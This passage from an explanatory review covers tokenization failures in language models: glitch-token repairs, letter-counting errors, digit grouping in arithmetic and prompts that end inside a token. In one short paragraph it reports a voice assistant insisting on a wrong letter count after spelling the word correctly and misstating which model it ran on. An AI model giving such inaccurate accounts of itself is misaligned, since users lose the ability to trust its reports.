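| Glitch tokens in the vocabulary, after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

Both models ended up with more glitch tokens than they had at the start. Normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens, so breaking a small share of the normal tokens outweighs fixing a large share of the glitch tokens. On Llama, the deletions fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

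The damage occurs because longer tokens are built from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also forms it when building "Infrastructure", a normal token. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the quiz on it. Similarly, in the toy vocabulary from the first section, deleting the rule that produces "lo" would also make "low" impossible to build.

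Deleting more merge rules, so that each string breaks into smaller pieces, doesn't reliably help. Going one level further back in the merge history lowered the fix rate on Llama to 33.14% but raised it on Qwen to 44.23%. Going back another level raised Llama's rate to 37.84% and lowered Qwen's to 38.61%. Each further level also broke more normal tokens.

### Replacing the token's number

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps the merge rules unchanged. After the tokenizer runs as usual, a small program replaces each glitch token in the output with a sequence of other tokens for the same bytes. "Infrastructure" stays a single token because the tokenizer can still form "rastructure" as an intermediate step. The program replaces "rastructure" only if it is a separate token in the final output.

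The developers build the table of replacements in advance. If a vocabulary contains normal tokens for "ra", "rast", "structure" and "ructure", the string "rastructure" can be written as [ra, structure] or [rast, ructure]. GlitchPatch considers any chain of normal tokens that spells the string and adds no more than eight tokens to the input. It ranks the chains by how often the model fails on their individual tokens and on neighbouring pairs of tokens, then keeps the best eight.

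Each of these has to pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test. GlitchPatch scores those that pass on 12 further questions:

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 × N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 × Δ / 8.

N_fix is the number of questions the model got wrong with the original token and gets right with the new sequence. N_reg is the number it originally got right and now gets wrong, m₊ is the total number it originally got right, and Δ is the number of added tokens.

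Suppose the model originally answered 6 of the 12 questions correctly. A two-token replacement that fixes five of the six wrong answers and breaks none of the right ones scores 5/12 − 0.02/8, or about 0.41. Breaking one right answer subtracts 2 × 1/6, which lowers the score to about 0.08, and breaking two makes it negative. The best candidate enters the table only if it scores above 0.05 and the model then answers four new questions correctly. Otherwise, the token keeps its original number.

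In a final test with differently worded questions, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens in ten models (range 80.50% to 91.04%). Glitch tokens fell from an average of 14.88% of the vocabulary to 2.27%. Much of the benefit comes from choosing a suitable sequence for each token. On three of the models, always using the two pieces from the token's last merge fixed only 38% to 44%. Splitting tokens into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%.

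The repair also helped on more realistic tasks, raising average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, as mentioned earlier, while the best competing repair reached 57.9%. Accuracy improved most on copying a sentence, from 39.5% to 65.7%, and least on code completion, from 52.6% to 68.3%. About a third of the answers were still wrong, partly because GlitchPatch had no replacement for 10% to 22% of the sampled tokens, depending on the model.

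This kind of repair can't fix the 1,473 glitch tokens (5.00%) on Qwen3.8-27B that have no alternative sequence. They are mostly very short, and a token for a single byte can't be split any further. GlitchPatch's success rate rose with the number of alternatives, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three possible sequences to 98.7% for those with more than 50.

### Zero regression by construction

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens in any of the ten models, which follows from its design. The replacement table lists only glitch tokens, so text without any of them produces the same numbers as before. The model's weights are also unchanged, so the same settings give the same probabilities. A normal token that passed the quiz before the repair therefore has to pass it afterwards.

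The guarantee doesn't cover text that contains a glitch token, where the replacement could disturb how the model processes the surrounding words. Tang and colleagues tested this with 1,500 questions about ordinary words near a repaired token. Six answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. On four standard benchmarks, replacements affected 489 test items across the ten models, correcting five answers and spoiling two. Any side effects on surrounding text therefore appear very small.

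Each GlitchPatch table fits one version of one model, so developers have to rebuild it after any further training. Rebuilding took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The table also covers only the tokens that the quiz flagged, so a glitch token that the quiz misses stays unrepaired.

### What it costs to change the model instead

The other repairs work inside the model. GlitchEdit, from the same paper as GlitchQuiz, blends a glitch token's embedding with those of up to ten normal neighbours. This requires no training and doesn't slow the model down. But in models that use the same embedding table for input and output, the edit can also affect what the model writes.

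Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to some of the later layers. It changes an existing weight matrix W to

W′ = W + λ (α/r) AB,

where A and B are two narrow matrices that training adjusts, r is their width and α is a fixed scaling factor. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 if it doesn't. The adapter adds less than 0.1% to the number of weights, but training it takes time. GlitchProber also has a repair mode, which pushes a glitch token's activations towards normal values while the model runs.

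Tang and colleagues ran all four repairs on the same ten models.

| Repair | What it changes | Average fix rate | Normal tokens broken | Average preparation time | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Extra weights | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | about 1% |
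| GlitchPatch | Input token numbers | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% |

The broken tokens are a tiny share of the roughly 1.6 million normal tokens in the ten vocabularies. For a company with a finished model, the larger problem may be having to retest the whole system after any change to the model's weights or how it runs.

GlitchCleaner's 713 broken tokens are puzzling. When λ is 0, the adapter contributes nothing, so prompts without glitch tokens should give the same results as before, as they do with GlitchPatch. Tang and colleagues suggest that the adapter may remain slightly active for other tokens. If so, their version of GlitchCleaner didn't turn the adapter off completely, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to GlitchCleaner.

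The fix rates in the table also need some caution, because GlitchPatch's developers measured all of them. Fan and colleagues reported a higher rate of 86.88% for GlitchCleaner, and Zhang and colleagues reported 50.06% for GlitchProber. The table's broader definition of a glitch token doesn't explain its lower figures, because GlitchCleaner fixed 68.3% and GlitchProber 22.9% even when Tang and colleagues counted only repetition failures. Differences in the models tested may explain some of the gap. Fan and colleagues also trained their adapter on the same prompt they used to identify glitch tokens, which may have raised their result.

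Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training the whole model on new examples, can damage a model far more than any of these repairs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 repetition exercises. Its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. The share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. With GlitchProber's repair instead, the model scored 41.7% on MMLU and solved 10.3% of the programming problems on the first attempt.

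Finding the tokens before the main training run would avoid most of this work. Land and Bartolo recommend that developers look for unreachable tokens as soon as they have built a tokenizer, and for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. At that point they can still change the vocabulary or the training text.

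## Why do fluent models miscount letters?

The best-known tokenization failure is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". There are three, but Rabe and colleagues recall that even the largest models used to answer two. The usual explanation, that models receive tokens instead of letters, is correct but incomplete. The token numbers still determine how many r's there are, and models also miscount things that tokenization doesn't hide.

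### Tokens hide letters but preserve the count

Each r in a text lies inside exactly one token, so the number of r's in the text is the sum of the numbers in its tokens. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, states this as a small theorem. If #ᵣ(z) is the number of r's in token z, then

#ᵣ(z₁z₂…zₙ) = #ᵣ(z₁) + #ᵣ(z₂) + … + #ᵣ(zₙ).

For GPT-4's split of "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", this gives

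#ᵣ(str) + #ᵣ(aw) + #ᵣ(berry) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

Any other split gives the same total, and when the whole word is one token, there is nothing to add.

A vocabulary is finite, so all these counts would fit in a table. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, and storing a count of each of the 26 letters for every token would take about 2.6 million small numbers, which is a small amount for a network with billions of weights. However, the formula relies on every plain English letter being a single byte. The two bytes of an é can end up in different tokens, so that neither token contains the whole letter.

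Boman's argument shows only that a model could count letters this way. A trained model may not have learned a token's spelling. It may represent which letters a token contains but not their positions. Or it may identify the right letters but count them incorrectly.

Some questions require more of these abilities than others. To tell whether "strawberry" contains a w, a model needs only the spelling of the word's tokens. To find the position of the b, it also has to add the lengths of the earlier tokens to the letter's place in its own token, which gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Counting the different letters in the word is harder than counting r's, because adding the tokens' totals can count the same letter twice. "Str", "aw" and "berry" have 3, 2 and 4 different letters, but the whole word has 8, not 9, because "str" and "berry" share an r.

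### How models learn to spell

Models have to infer most spellings from ordinary text. They get some clues from seeing the same word as different tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, suggested that this variation is how models learn which letters a token contains.

Early studies looked for this knowledge in the embeddings. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small network to spell tokens from their embeddings alone, then tested it on tokens it had not seen in training. It spelled some of them correctly, so the embeddings must contain some information about letters. Kaushal and Mahowald trained a classifier on an easier task, detecting whether a token contains a given letter, such as the t in "star". With GPT-J's embeddings, it scored 93.7 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed letters and false alarms. Common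 tokens weren't necessarily easier than rare ones.

The order of the letters is harder to recover. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained classifiers to predict each letter of a token from its embedding in four models with roughly 7 billion weights each. In the three models with large vocabularies, the classifiers got the first letter right more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. In the fourth, Amber, even the first letter was hard to recover.

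Yet the models spelled much better than these results suggest. Given three examples of words written with spaces between the letters, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of the tokens perfectly, and Amber spelled 58.86%. Hiraoka and Inui therefore trained more classifiers, this time on the output of each layer. The classifiers' accuracy jumped partway through the network, a little before the middle in Llama 3 8B, and by the last layer it closely matched the model's own spelling accuracy. That match is expected, because the last layer determines which letter the model writes next. The earlier jump suggests that a model rebuilds much of a token's spelling in its middle and later layers.

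Models can spell a whole word and still fail to name its fourth letter. This may be because a model that spells a word writes one letter at a time and can use the letters it has already written, whereas a model that has to name the fourth letter immediately must work out the first three internally.

### Knowing the letters and still miscounting

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for the point inside the network where letter counting fails. They gave small open models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would have scored 33%, and the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly across the three numbers.

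But simple classifiers could usually read the correct letter count from the models' activations. In Qwen2.5 3B, their accuracy was above 90% for single tokens in the early layers and above 80% for whole words. It dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The last layer then raised the probability of the model's habitual answer, by about 30% in Qwen2.5 3B and 7% in Llama 3.2 3B. Models with up to 9 billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

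Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The evidence for suppression is fairly direct, but the evidence that the models had already counted is weaker, because a classifier trained to output a count may do some of the adding itself. Its success could mean only that the model has the information about letters needed to count them.

Models also miscount whole words. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times a word repeats in a list and found that tokenization explained none of their errors. Classifiers could read the right number from every layer after the embeddings, but a block about 85% to 93% of the way through the network overwrote it with a fixed wrong answer. Disabling that block changed the output.

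The results for lists of different items are similar. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted random strings 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately than the comparison items, although the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. One Qwen model was strongly biased toward even numbers. Given 11 multi-word items, it answered 12 in 85% of cases.

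In a viral video from September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, rather than four, even after correctly spelling out "s-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n" (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). The voice mode said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that it was using an older model, GPT-Live-1.

Better knowledge of spelling solves only part of the problem. When Rabe and colleagues built each token's spelling into its embedding, a small model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to only 27.4%.

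### Is it the number of tokens or their length?

If tokenization causes miscounting, accuracy should depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. Two large benchmarks have tested this and appear to disagree.

For *CHARBENCH*, a benchmark first released in August 2025, Uzan and Pinter (2026) drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text. They asked seven models four kinds of question and told them to reply with only a number. The strongest model was GPT-4o, so these results describe models that are now old.

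| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi" (4) | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count different letters | "balloon" (5) | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence | e in "cheese" (2) | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence | n in "cinnamon" (7) | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The "strawberry" question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. The position tasks number letters from 0, which may have caused some mistakes.

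Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with various properties of the word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative one means that accuracy falls as the property increases.

| Property | Counting one letter, average | Counting one letter, GPT-4o | First occurrence, average | First occurrence, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −0.307 | −0.340 | −0.306 | −0.170 |
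| Word length | −0.209 | −0.099 | −0.185 | −0.136 |
| Number of tokens | −0.048 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.059 |
| Average token length | −0.136 | −0.083 | −0.160 | −0.158 |
| Length of the token with the letter | – | – | −0.230 | −0.245 |

When models counted a letter, their accuracy depended mostly on how many times the letter occurred and hardly at all on the number of tokens. Adding may get harder with each occurrence, but guessing could produce the same pattern, since a model that always answers 1 is right only when the letter occurs once. Uzan and Pinter found that models tend to undercount. A habit of guessing low could also explain why Mistral 7B, the weakest model overall, beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on this task by almost ten points, and why its accuracy had the strongest correlation with the correct count (−0.531).

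Tokenization mattered more when models had to find a position. The length of the token containing the letter best predicted GPT-4o's errors, but in weaker models the position itself was often a better predictor.

In *SyntaxBench* (October 2026), Larni, Nahed and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion, that tokenization strongly shapes accuracy. They tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights, and one task was to state how many characters a string has. Without explicit reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token English words to 46.2% for words that take six or more tokens.

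That drop is weak evidence, because words with more tokens are usually also longer. The one-token figure also comes from only 44 items, 43 of them correct. Comparing English words with random strings with the same number of tokens doesn't control for length either, because English text in the benchmark averages 3.169 characters per token and random strings average 1.892. At these rates, a six-token English word has about 19 characters and a six-token random string about 11. The random strings may have done better in these comparisons just because they were shorter.

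The benchmark also contains a better comparison, which pairs each English word with a random string that has the same number of letters. A 10-letter English word takes about 3.4 tokens on average, and a random 10-letter string takes about 5.4. When Larni and colleagues tested models on string length with four worked examples in the prompt, the random strings were mostly easier, which is the opposite of what we would expect if having more tokens made the task harder.

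| Model | Explicit reasoning | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | no | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | no | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | no | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | no | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | yes | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | yes | 92.5% | 100.0% |

Only the smallest model did better on English words. Across all tasks and settings, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those 25. The rest did not, partly because many scores were already close to 100%.

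The two benchmarks' results therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. A larger number of tokens does not seem to cause errors by itself in either benchmark. Long tokens are a more likely cause, because a model has to know more letters for each one. For example, Gemma 4 31B counted 11 letters in "undeclared" instead of 10 when it received the word as "unde", "cl" and "ared". The effect of long tokens seems stronger for questions about word length and letter position than for counting a single letter.

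Even the matched comparison can't isolate the effect of tokenization, because random strings differ from English words in familiarity as well as in tokens. A model might estimate the length of a familiar word but process an unfamiliar string in more detail. A cleaner test keeps the string the same and changes only its tokens, for instance by giving the model each letter as a separate token.

### Finding a position in a long text

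The hardest task in SyntaxBench is to copy the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. With four examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b got 6.75% right, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. Without examples, gpt-oss-20b got 7.4% right.

Small errors are especially damaging here because they accumulate. A model that calculates a position from token lengths has to get every earlier length right, unless its mistakes cancel out. If it got each length right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 200 lengths right in a row would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

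Larni and colleagues describe the task as beyond every model they evaluated, but their setup also made it harder. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters. A model might write out the characters one at a time to number them reliably, which would take over 4,000 tokens for an average document if each character and each separator needed one token. Runs without explicit reasoning were limited to 2,048 tokens, and runs with it to 8,192. The most obvious method may therefore have been impossible in many runs.

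### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a model counting the letters in "strawberry" first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", those letters become part of its input when it works out the total. It no longer has to retrieve the spelling and add up the letters at the same time.

Explicit reasoning raised Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy at determining the length of English words from 96.5% to 100%. Its effect on palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained.

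| Worked examples | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

When the prompt included four examples, reasoning lowered the share of real palindromes the model recognized from 90.75% to 77.25%, while its accuracy on other strings barely changed. Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning can interfere with decisions a model already makes well, but that doesn't explain why reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples. The examples may be responsible, because each one shows an answer without reasoning and could encourage the model to cut its own reasoning short.

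Larni and colleagues also report that reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four of the six tasks. However, they recorded zero reasoning tokens for that model, so it may not have reasoned at all.

### How well do the strongest models do?

By late 2026, the strongest models rarely fail on simple text tasks when they have time to reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models without tools on questions that most people can answer. Its group of mathematical and algorithmic questions has 40 sets of four similar questions. Six sets involve reordering, reversing or editing strings, and the others include arithmetic, sorting and following strict instructions. A model gets full credit for a set only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts.

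On this demanding measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 83.3%. These scores cover more than string tasks, but they limit how badly a model can have done on those tasks. Even if all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were in the six string sets, it would have scored about 89% on them.

These results depend heavily on reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the mathematical and algorithmic group fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on questions about images fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Smaller models still had trouble reporting their own results. The study found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, mostly among the smallest models. In 42 of these cases, the model worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote a different one.

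People make these mistakes too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people to list the capital letters in a sentence, three left out or added a letter.

A model that can run code can count letters with one short command. Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for the strongest models with tools, but their remaining errors should mostly come from miscopying the word or not using the tool. The "seventeen" video illustrates the second problem. According to the OpenAI employee, the voice mode could have passed the question to a stronger model but didn't, even after the user repeatedly objected.

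### Did models learn to count or just learn the answer?

A correct answer to the "strawberry" question is now poor evidence that a model can count letters, because the question is so famous that a model may have learned the answer. Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that the most advanced models answered it correctly but still failed on slight variations. For example, adding an extra r to "strawberry" and a parenthesis made Gemini miscount. Models also failed on other misspelled words and on an invented word.

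Changing a word's spelling helps to separate memory from counting. A model that has memorized "three" will probably give the same answer when the word has four r's, while a model that counts should answer "four". An invented word is a stronger test because it has no familiar answer to remember. Kelly and colleagues observed a related error in newer models. In 8% of the wrong answers in their study, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the changed detail.

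Rabe and colleagues also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers trained recent models specifically on the "strawberry" question. That is plausible, but a model could also have learned the answer from the many web pages that discuss it. The failures on altered words were selected from only a few attempts, so they show that the problem persisted in late 2025 but not how common it was.

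## What goes wrong when token boundaries cut through numbers, code and unfinished words?

A tokenizer can split the same characters differently depending on their neighbours. In GPT-4's tokenizer, 456 on its own is one token, but 1456 becomes "145" and "6". This causes errors when a task needs those characters as a unit. For example, adding long numbers is easier if the tokens follow place value, and searching a text is easier if the search string has the same tokens wherever it occurs. A similar problem arises when a prompt stops partway through what would normally be a single token.

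### Adding numbers in groups of three

The commas in 8,302,080 group the digits from the right, so the last group always holds the hundreds, tens and ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Singh and Strouse (2024) illustrate the difference in *Tokenization counts* with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
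|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two corresponding tokens: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. If a group's sum were above 999, 1 would be carried to the group on its left.

When digits are grouped from the left, the answer's extra digit shifts every boundary by one place, so the token 315 is not the sum of 208 and 945. Its 3 comes from the last digits of 830 and 352 (0 + 2, plus a carry), and its 1 and 5 come from the first two digits of 208 and 945, again with carries.

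Singh and Strouse couldn't change OpenAI's tokenizer, so they added commas to the numbers to make it group the digits from the right. They tested 90 sums of numbers with 7 to 9 digits, with eight worked examples in each prompt. The commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Other separators, such as # or $, worked about as well, so the familiar look of commas doesn't explain the gain. Separators that grouped the digits from the left added just as many tokens but didn't help, which rules out the extra tokens as the cause.

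In a larger set of 1,300 sums, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when the numbers were written without commas and the answer was longer than both of them. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the example above, the fourth digit is the 3 that begins "315", where the answer's tokens stop matching those of the two numbers. The number of carries in a sum made little difference.

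Mismatched digit groups did not always cause errors, though. GPT-3.5 got about 94% of 900 sums right when the numbers were written without commas and the answer had as many digits as the longer number. Two thirds of those sums combined numbers of different lengths, whose groups don't line up. The model was apparently accurate as long as the answer's groups matched those of at least one of the numbers.

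### How current tokenizers group digits

Developers still disagree about the best way to group digits.

| Method | 1234567 becomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threes from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-4o, gpt-oss, Llama 3, Claude, Motif 3 |
| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Phi, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Threes from the right | 1, 234, 567 | Arcee Trinity Large |

The entries for gpt-oss, Llama 3 and Qwen come from *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), and those for Gemma, Mistral and Phi come from *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's current tokenizer, but *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a reverse-engineered version that groups digits the way GPT-4o's does. *Motif 3* (2026) shows that developers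 still choose this method for new models.

Giving each digit its own token avoids the alignment problem, but numbers then take more tokens. Arcee's developers chose to group digits from the right because of Singh and Strouse's results. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), their first pattern for doing this could take minutes on a single document with a very long run of digits. They replaced it with three simpler steps, the first of which caps such runs at 510 characters.

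Digit grouping still affected some models released after GPT-4. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 10-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2% by regrouping the digits from the right.

The evidence for larger models is less direct. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 336 arithmetic problems in several number formats. Some of the models did at least as well with American-style commas as with plain digits, which fits the earlier result. But familiarity with the format also matters. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the digits of 922,436.38 and of the European form 922.436,38 into the same groups, yet the study's statistical model estimates that the odds of a correct answer are about ten times lower for the European form. Reddy and colleagues suggest that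 models mostly see digit groups separated by full stops in IP addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic.

It is also unclear whether better digit groups improve a model in general. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, trained small models that differed only in their tokenizers. Tokenizers whose boundaries came closer to grouping digits from the right tended to produce models that predicted code better, but these models didn't solve significantly more programming tasks. They also tended to do worse on an English grammar test, where digits should hardly matter. Meister traces the grammar result to a few tokenizers built with a method other than BPE, and the code result could have a similar cause. None of these outcomes measures arithmetic directly.

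A model that reasons before answering can work around awkward digit groups. In Singh and Strouse's tests, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well when it first rewrote the problem with commas as when the prompt already included them. But reasoning can take many tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 generated an average of 3,779 tokens per addition problem at its highest reasoning setting and 21 at its lowest. Kelly and colleagues' scores suggest that the strongest models of late 2026 make few mistakes in simple arithmetic when they reason, but the scores don't measure how much of the reasoning goes into overcoming the digit groups.

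### Simulating string operations

Programs often search for one string inside another, and a model that predicts a program's output has to simulate the search. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) examined a code world model, a language model trained to simulate Python programs by predicting every variable's value after each line. On a benchmark of 800 short programs, strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the model's wrong answers.

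One of the failures involved Python's rsplit function, which cuts a string wherever a given separator occurs. Cutting "a-.-.b" at "-." should leave "a", an empty string and "b". On its own, "-." is token 14863. Inside "a-.-.b", the tokenizer produces five tokens instead:

- a
- \-
- .-
- .
- b

The middle token joins the end of the first separator to the start of the second, so token 14863 never appears. The model can find the separators only from the characters that make up the three punctuation tokens, and its answer was wrong.

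Another of Rahmani's examples fits this explanation less well. The model had to find " B " (with a space on each side) in " BaB ". The string isn't there, so the correct result is −1, but the model reported a match at position 1. Comparing tokens would have given the right answer, because the first token of " B " doesn't occur among the tokens of " BaB ".

To measure how errors build up, Rahmani selected 15 string functions that the model usually simulated correctly one at a time. He then chained them at random into 100 programs for each chain length. The last column of the table shows what accuracy would be if each step independently had a 95.3% chance of success.

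| Operations in the chain | Correct | Expected from single operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

Accuracy therefore fell much faster than we would expect from the single-step error rate. With numbers, lists and other non-string values, the model got every five-step chain right, though Rahmani tested only ten per data type. Hidden intermediate values weren't the main problem either, because accuracy on five-step string chains rose only to 28% when he rewrote the failed programs to show those values.

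Rahmani's explanation is that each operation can change a string's tokens substantially, which makes the next step less reliable. But some of the functions also make strings longer, which could cause errors by itself. A more direct test would give the model the same strings split into different tokens. Without such a test, the evidence supports little more than Rahmani's statement that the results are "consistent with" a tokenization problem.

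### Prompts that stop inside a token

Some interfaces, such as autocomplete in a code editor, have a model continue the user's text directly. This forces a token boundary where the prompt ends. If a single token would normally span that point in the completed text, the model receives a sequence that rarely appeared in its training data.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Hello wor", which the open model OLMo 2 receives as the tokens "Hello" and " wor". The model gives the obvious continuation, "ld", a probability of about 0.0005, because " world" is a single token in the training data and "ld" never follows " wor" there. After "Hello" alone, " world" has a probability of 0.03, about 60 times higher, even though the prompt contains less information.

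Conditional probability gives a better answer. Suppose that after "Hello" the model assigns 3% to " world" and 1% in total to all other tokens that begin with " wor". If we ignore words that take several tokens, the probability of " world", given that the text continues with " wor", is

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 75%.

A space at the end of a prompt causes the same problem. Most word tokens include the space before the word, so "Hello " ends in a separate space token. Adding " world" would then double the space, and the token "world" rarely follows a separate space token in the training data. Guides therefore advise against ending prompts with a space. Numbers can be an exception, because Llama 3's tokenizer puts spaces and digits in separate tokens. The addition prompts in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) end with a space so that the answer begins with a new token.

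Ending a prompt on a complete word usually avoids the problem in English, where tokens rarely continue past a space, but not always in other languages or in code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, counted how often a boundary between words or code symbols falls inside a token. Across seven tokenizers, this happened at 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and at 3% to 38% in German, which writes compounds as one word. In code, it happened after more than half of the punctuation marks for every tokenizer except Gemma's. For example, "():" can be a single token in Python, so a prompt that ends with "def main()" cuts that token in two.

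Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a text and gave them the start of the repetition, cut off inside a token. Qwen3 32B continued correctly in 15.36% of the Chinese cases, compared with 93.92% when the prompt ended at the previous token boundary. The researchers chose prompts that trigger the problem, so these figures measure how severe the problem is when it occurs, not how often it occurs.

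Larger models did no better. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly and so assign less probability to the obvious continuation of a cut token.

### Token healing and byte-by-byte sampling

A simple fix is token healing, which Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023) described in *The Art of Prompt Design*. The software removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose a replacement only from tokens consistent with the removed text. For "Hello wor", it removes " wor", and the model can choose " world".

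Removing the last token of a prompt doesn't always fix the problem of an unfinished word. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example "Hello, worl", whose last token is "l". Removing it leaves "Hello, wor", which still ends inside "world". The model generates "l" again, and the result is "Hello, worlwide".

ByteSampler, developed by Hayase and colleagues, determines how far to back up. It finds every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce for a text beginning with the prompt, where the last token may extend past the prompt's end. It picks one of these sequences at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and the model then continues normally. This is exact, apart from any probability that the model gives to non-canonical sequences.

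These sequences can differ only in how they split the last few characters of the prompt, so the calculation stays small. For 100-character snippets, ByteSampler processed an average of 24.24 tokens, compared with 23.51 for the plain prompt. An earlier exact method that also included non-canonical sequences would have needed to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens.

Xu and colleagues tested both fixes on Qwen3 32B with their repetition task. The last row gives the average number of extra model runs ByteSampler needed per prompt.

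| | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ends at a token boundary | 93.92% | 89.45% | 88.48% |
| Prompt ends inside a token | 15.36% | 16.43% | 5.05% |
| With token healing | 99.08% | 83.16% | 94.09% |
| With ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra runs for ByteSampler | 0.65 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

Ordinary text is harder because the right continuation isn't already in the prompt. When Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random points, a small OLMo 2 model predicted the next character correctly 29.5% of the time. Token healing raised this to 71.6% and used an average of 0.43 extra tokens of computation, while ByteSampler raised it to 81.6% and used 1.72. Removing more tokens from the end of the prompt without an exact calculation raised accuracy to 76.3% with two tokens removed, but accuracy fell to 75.4% with four.

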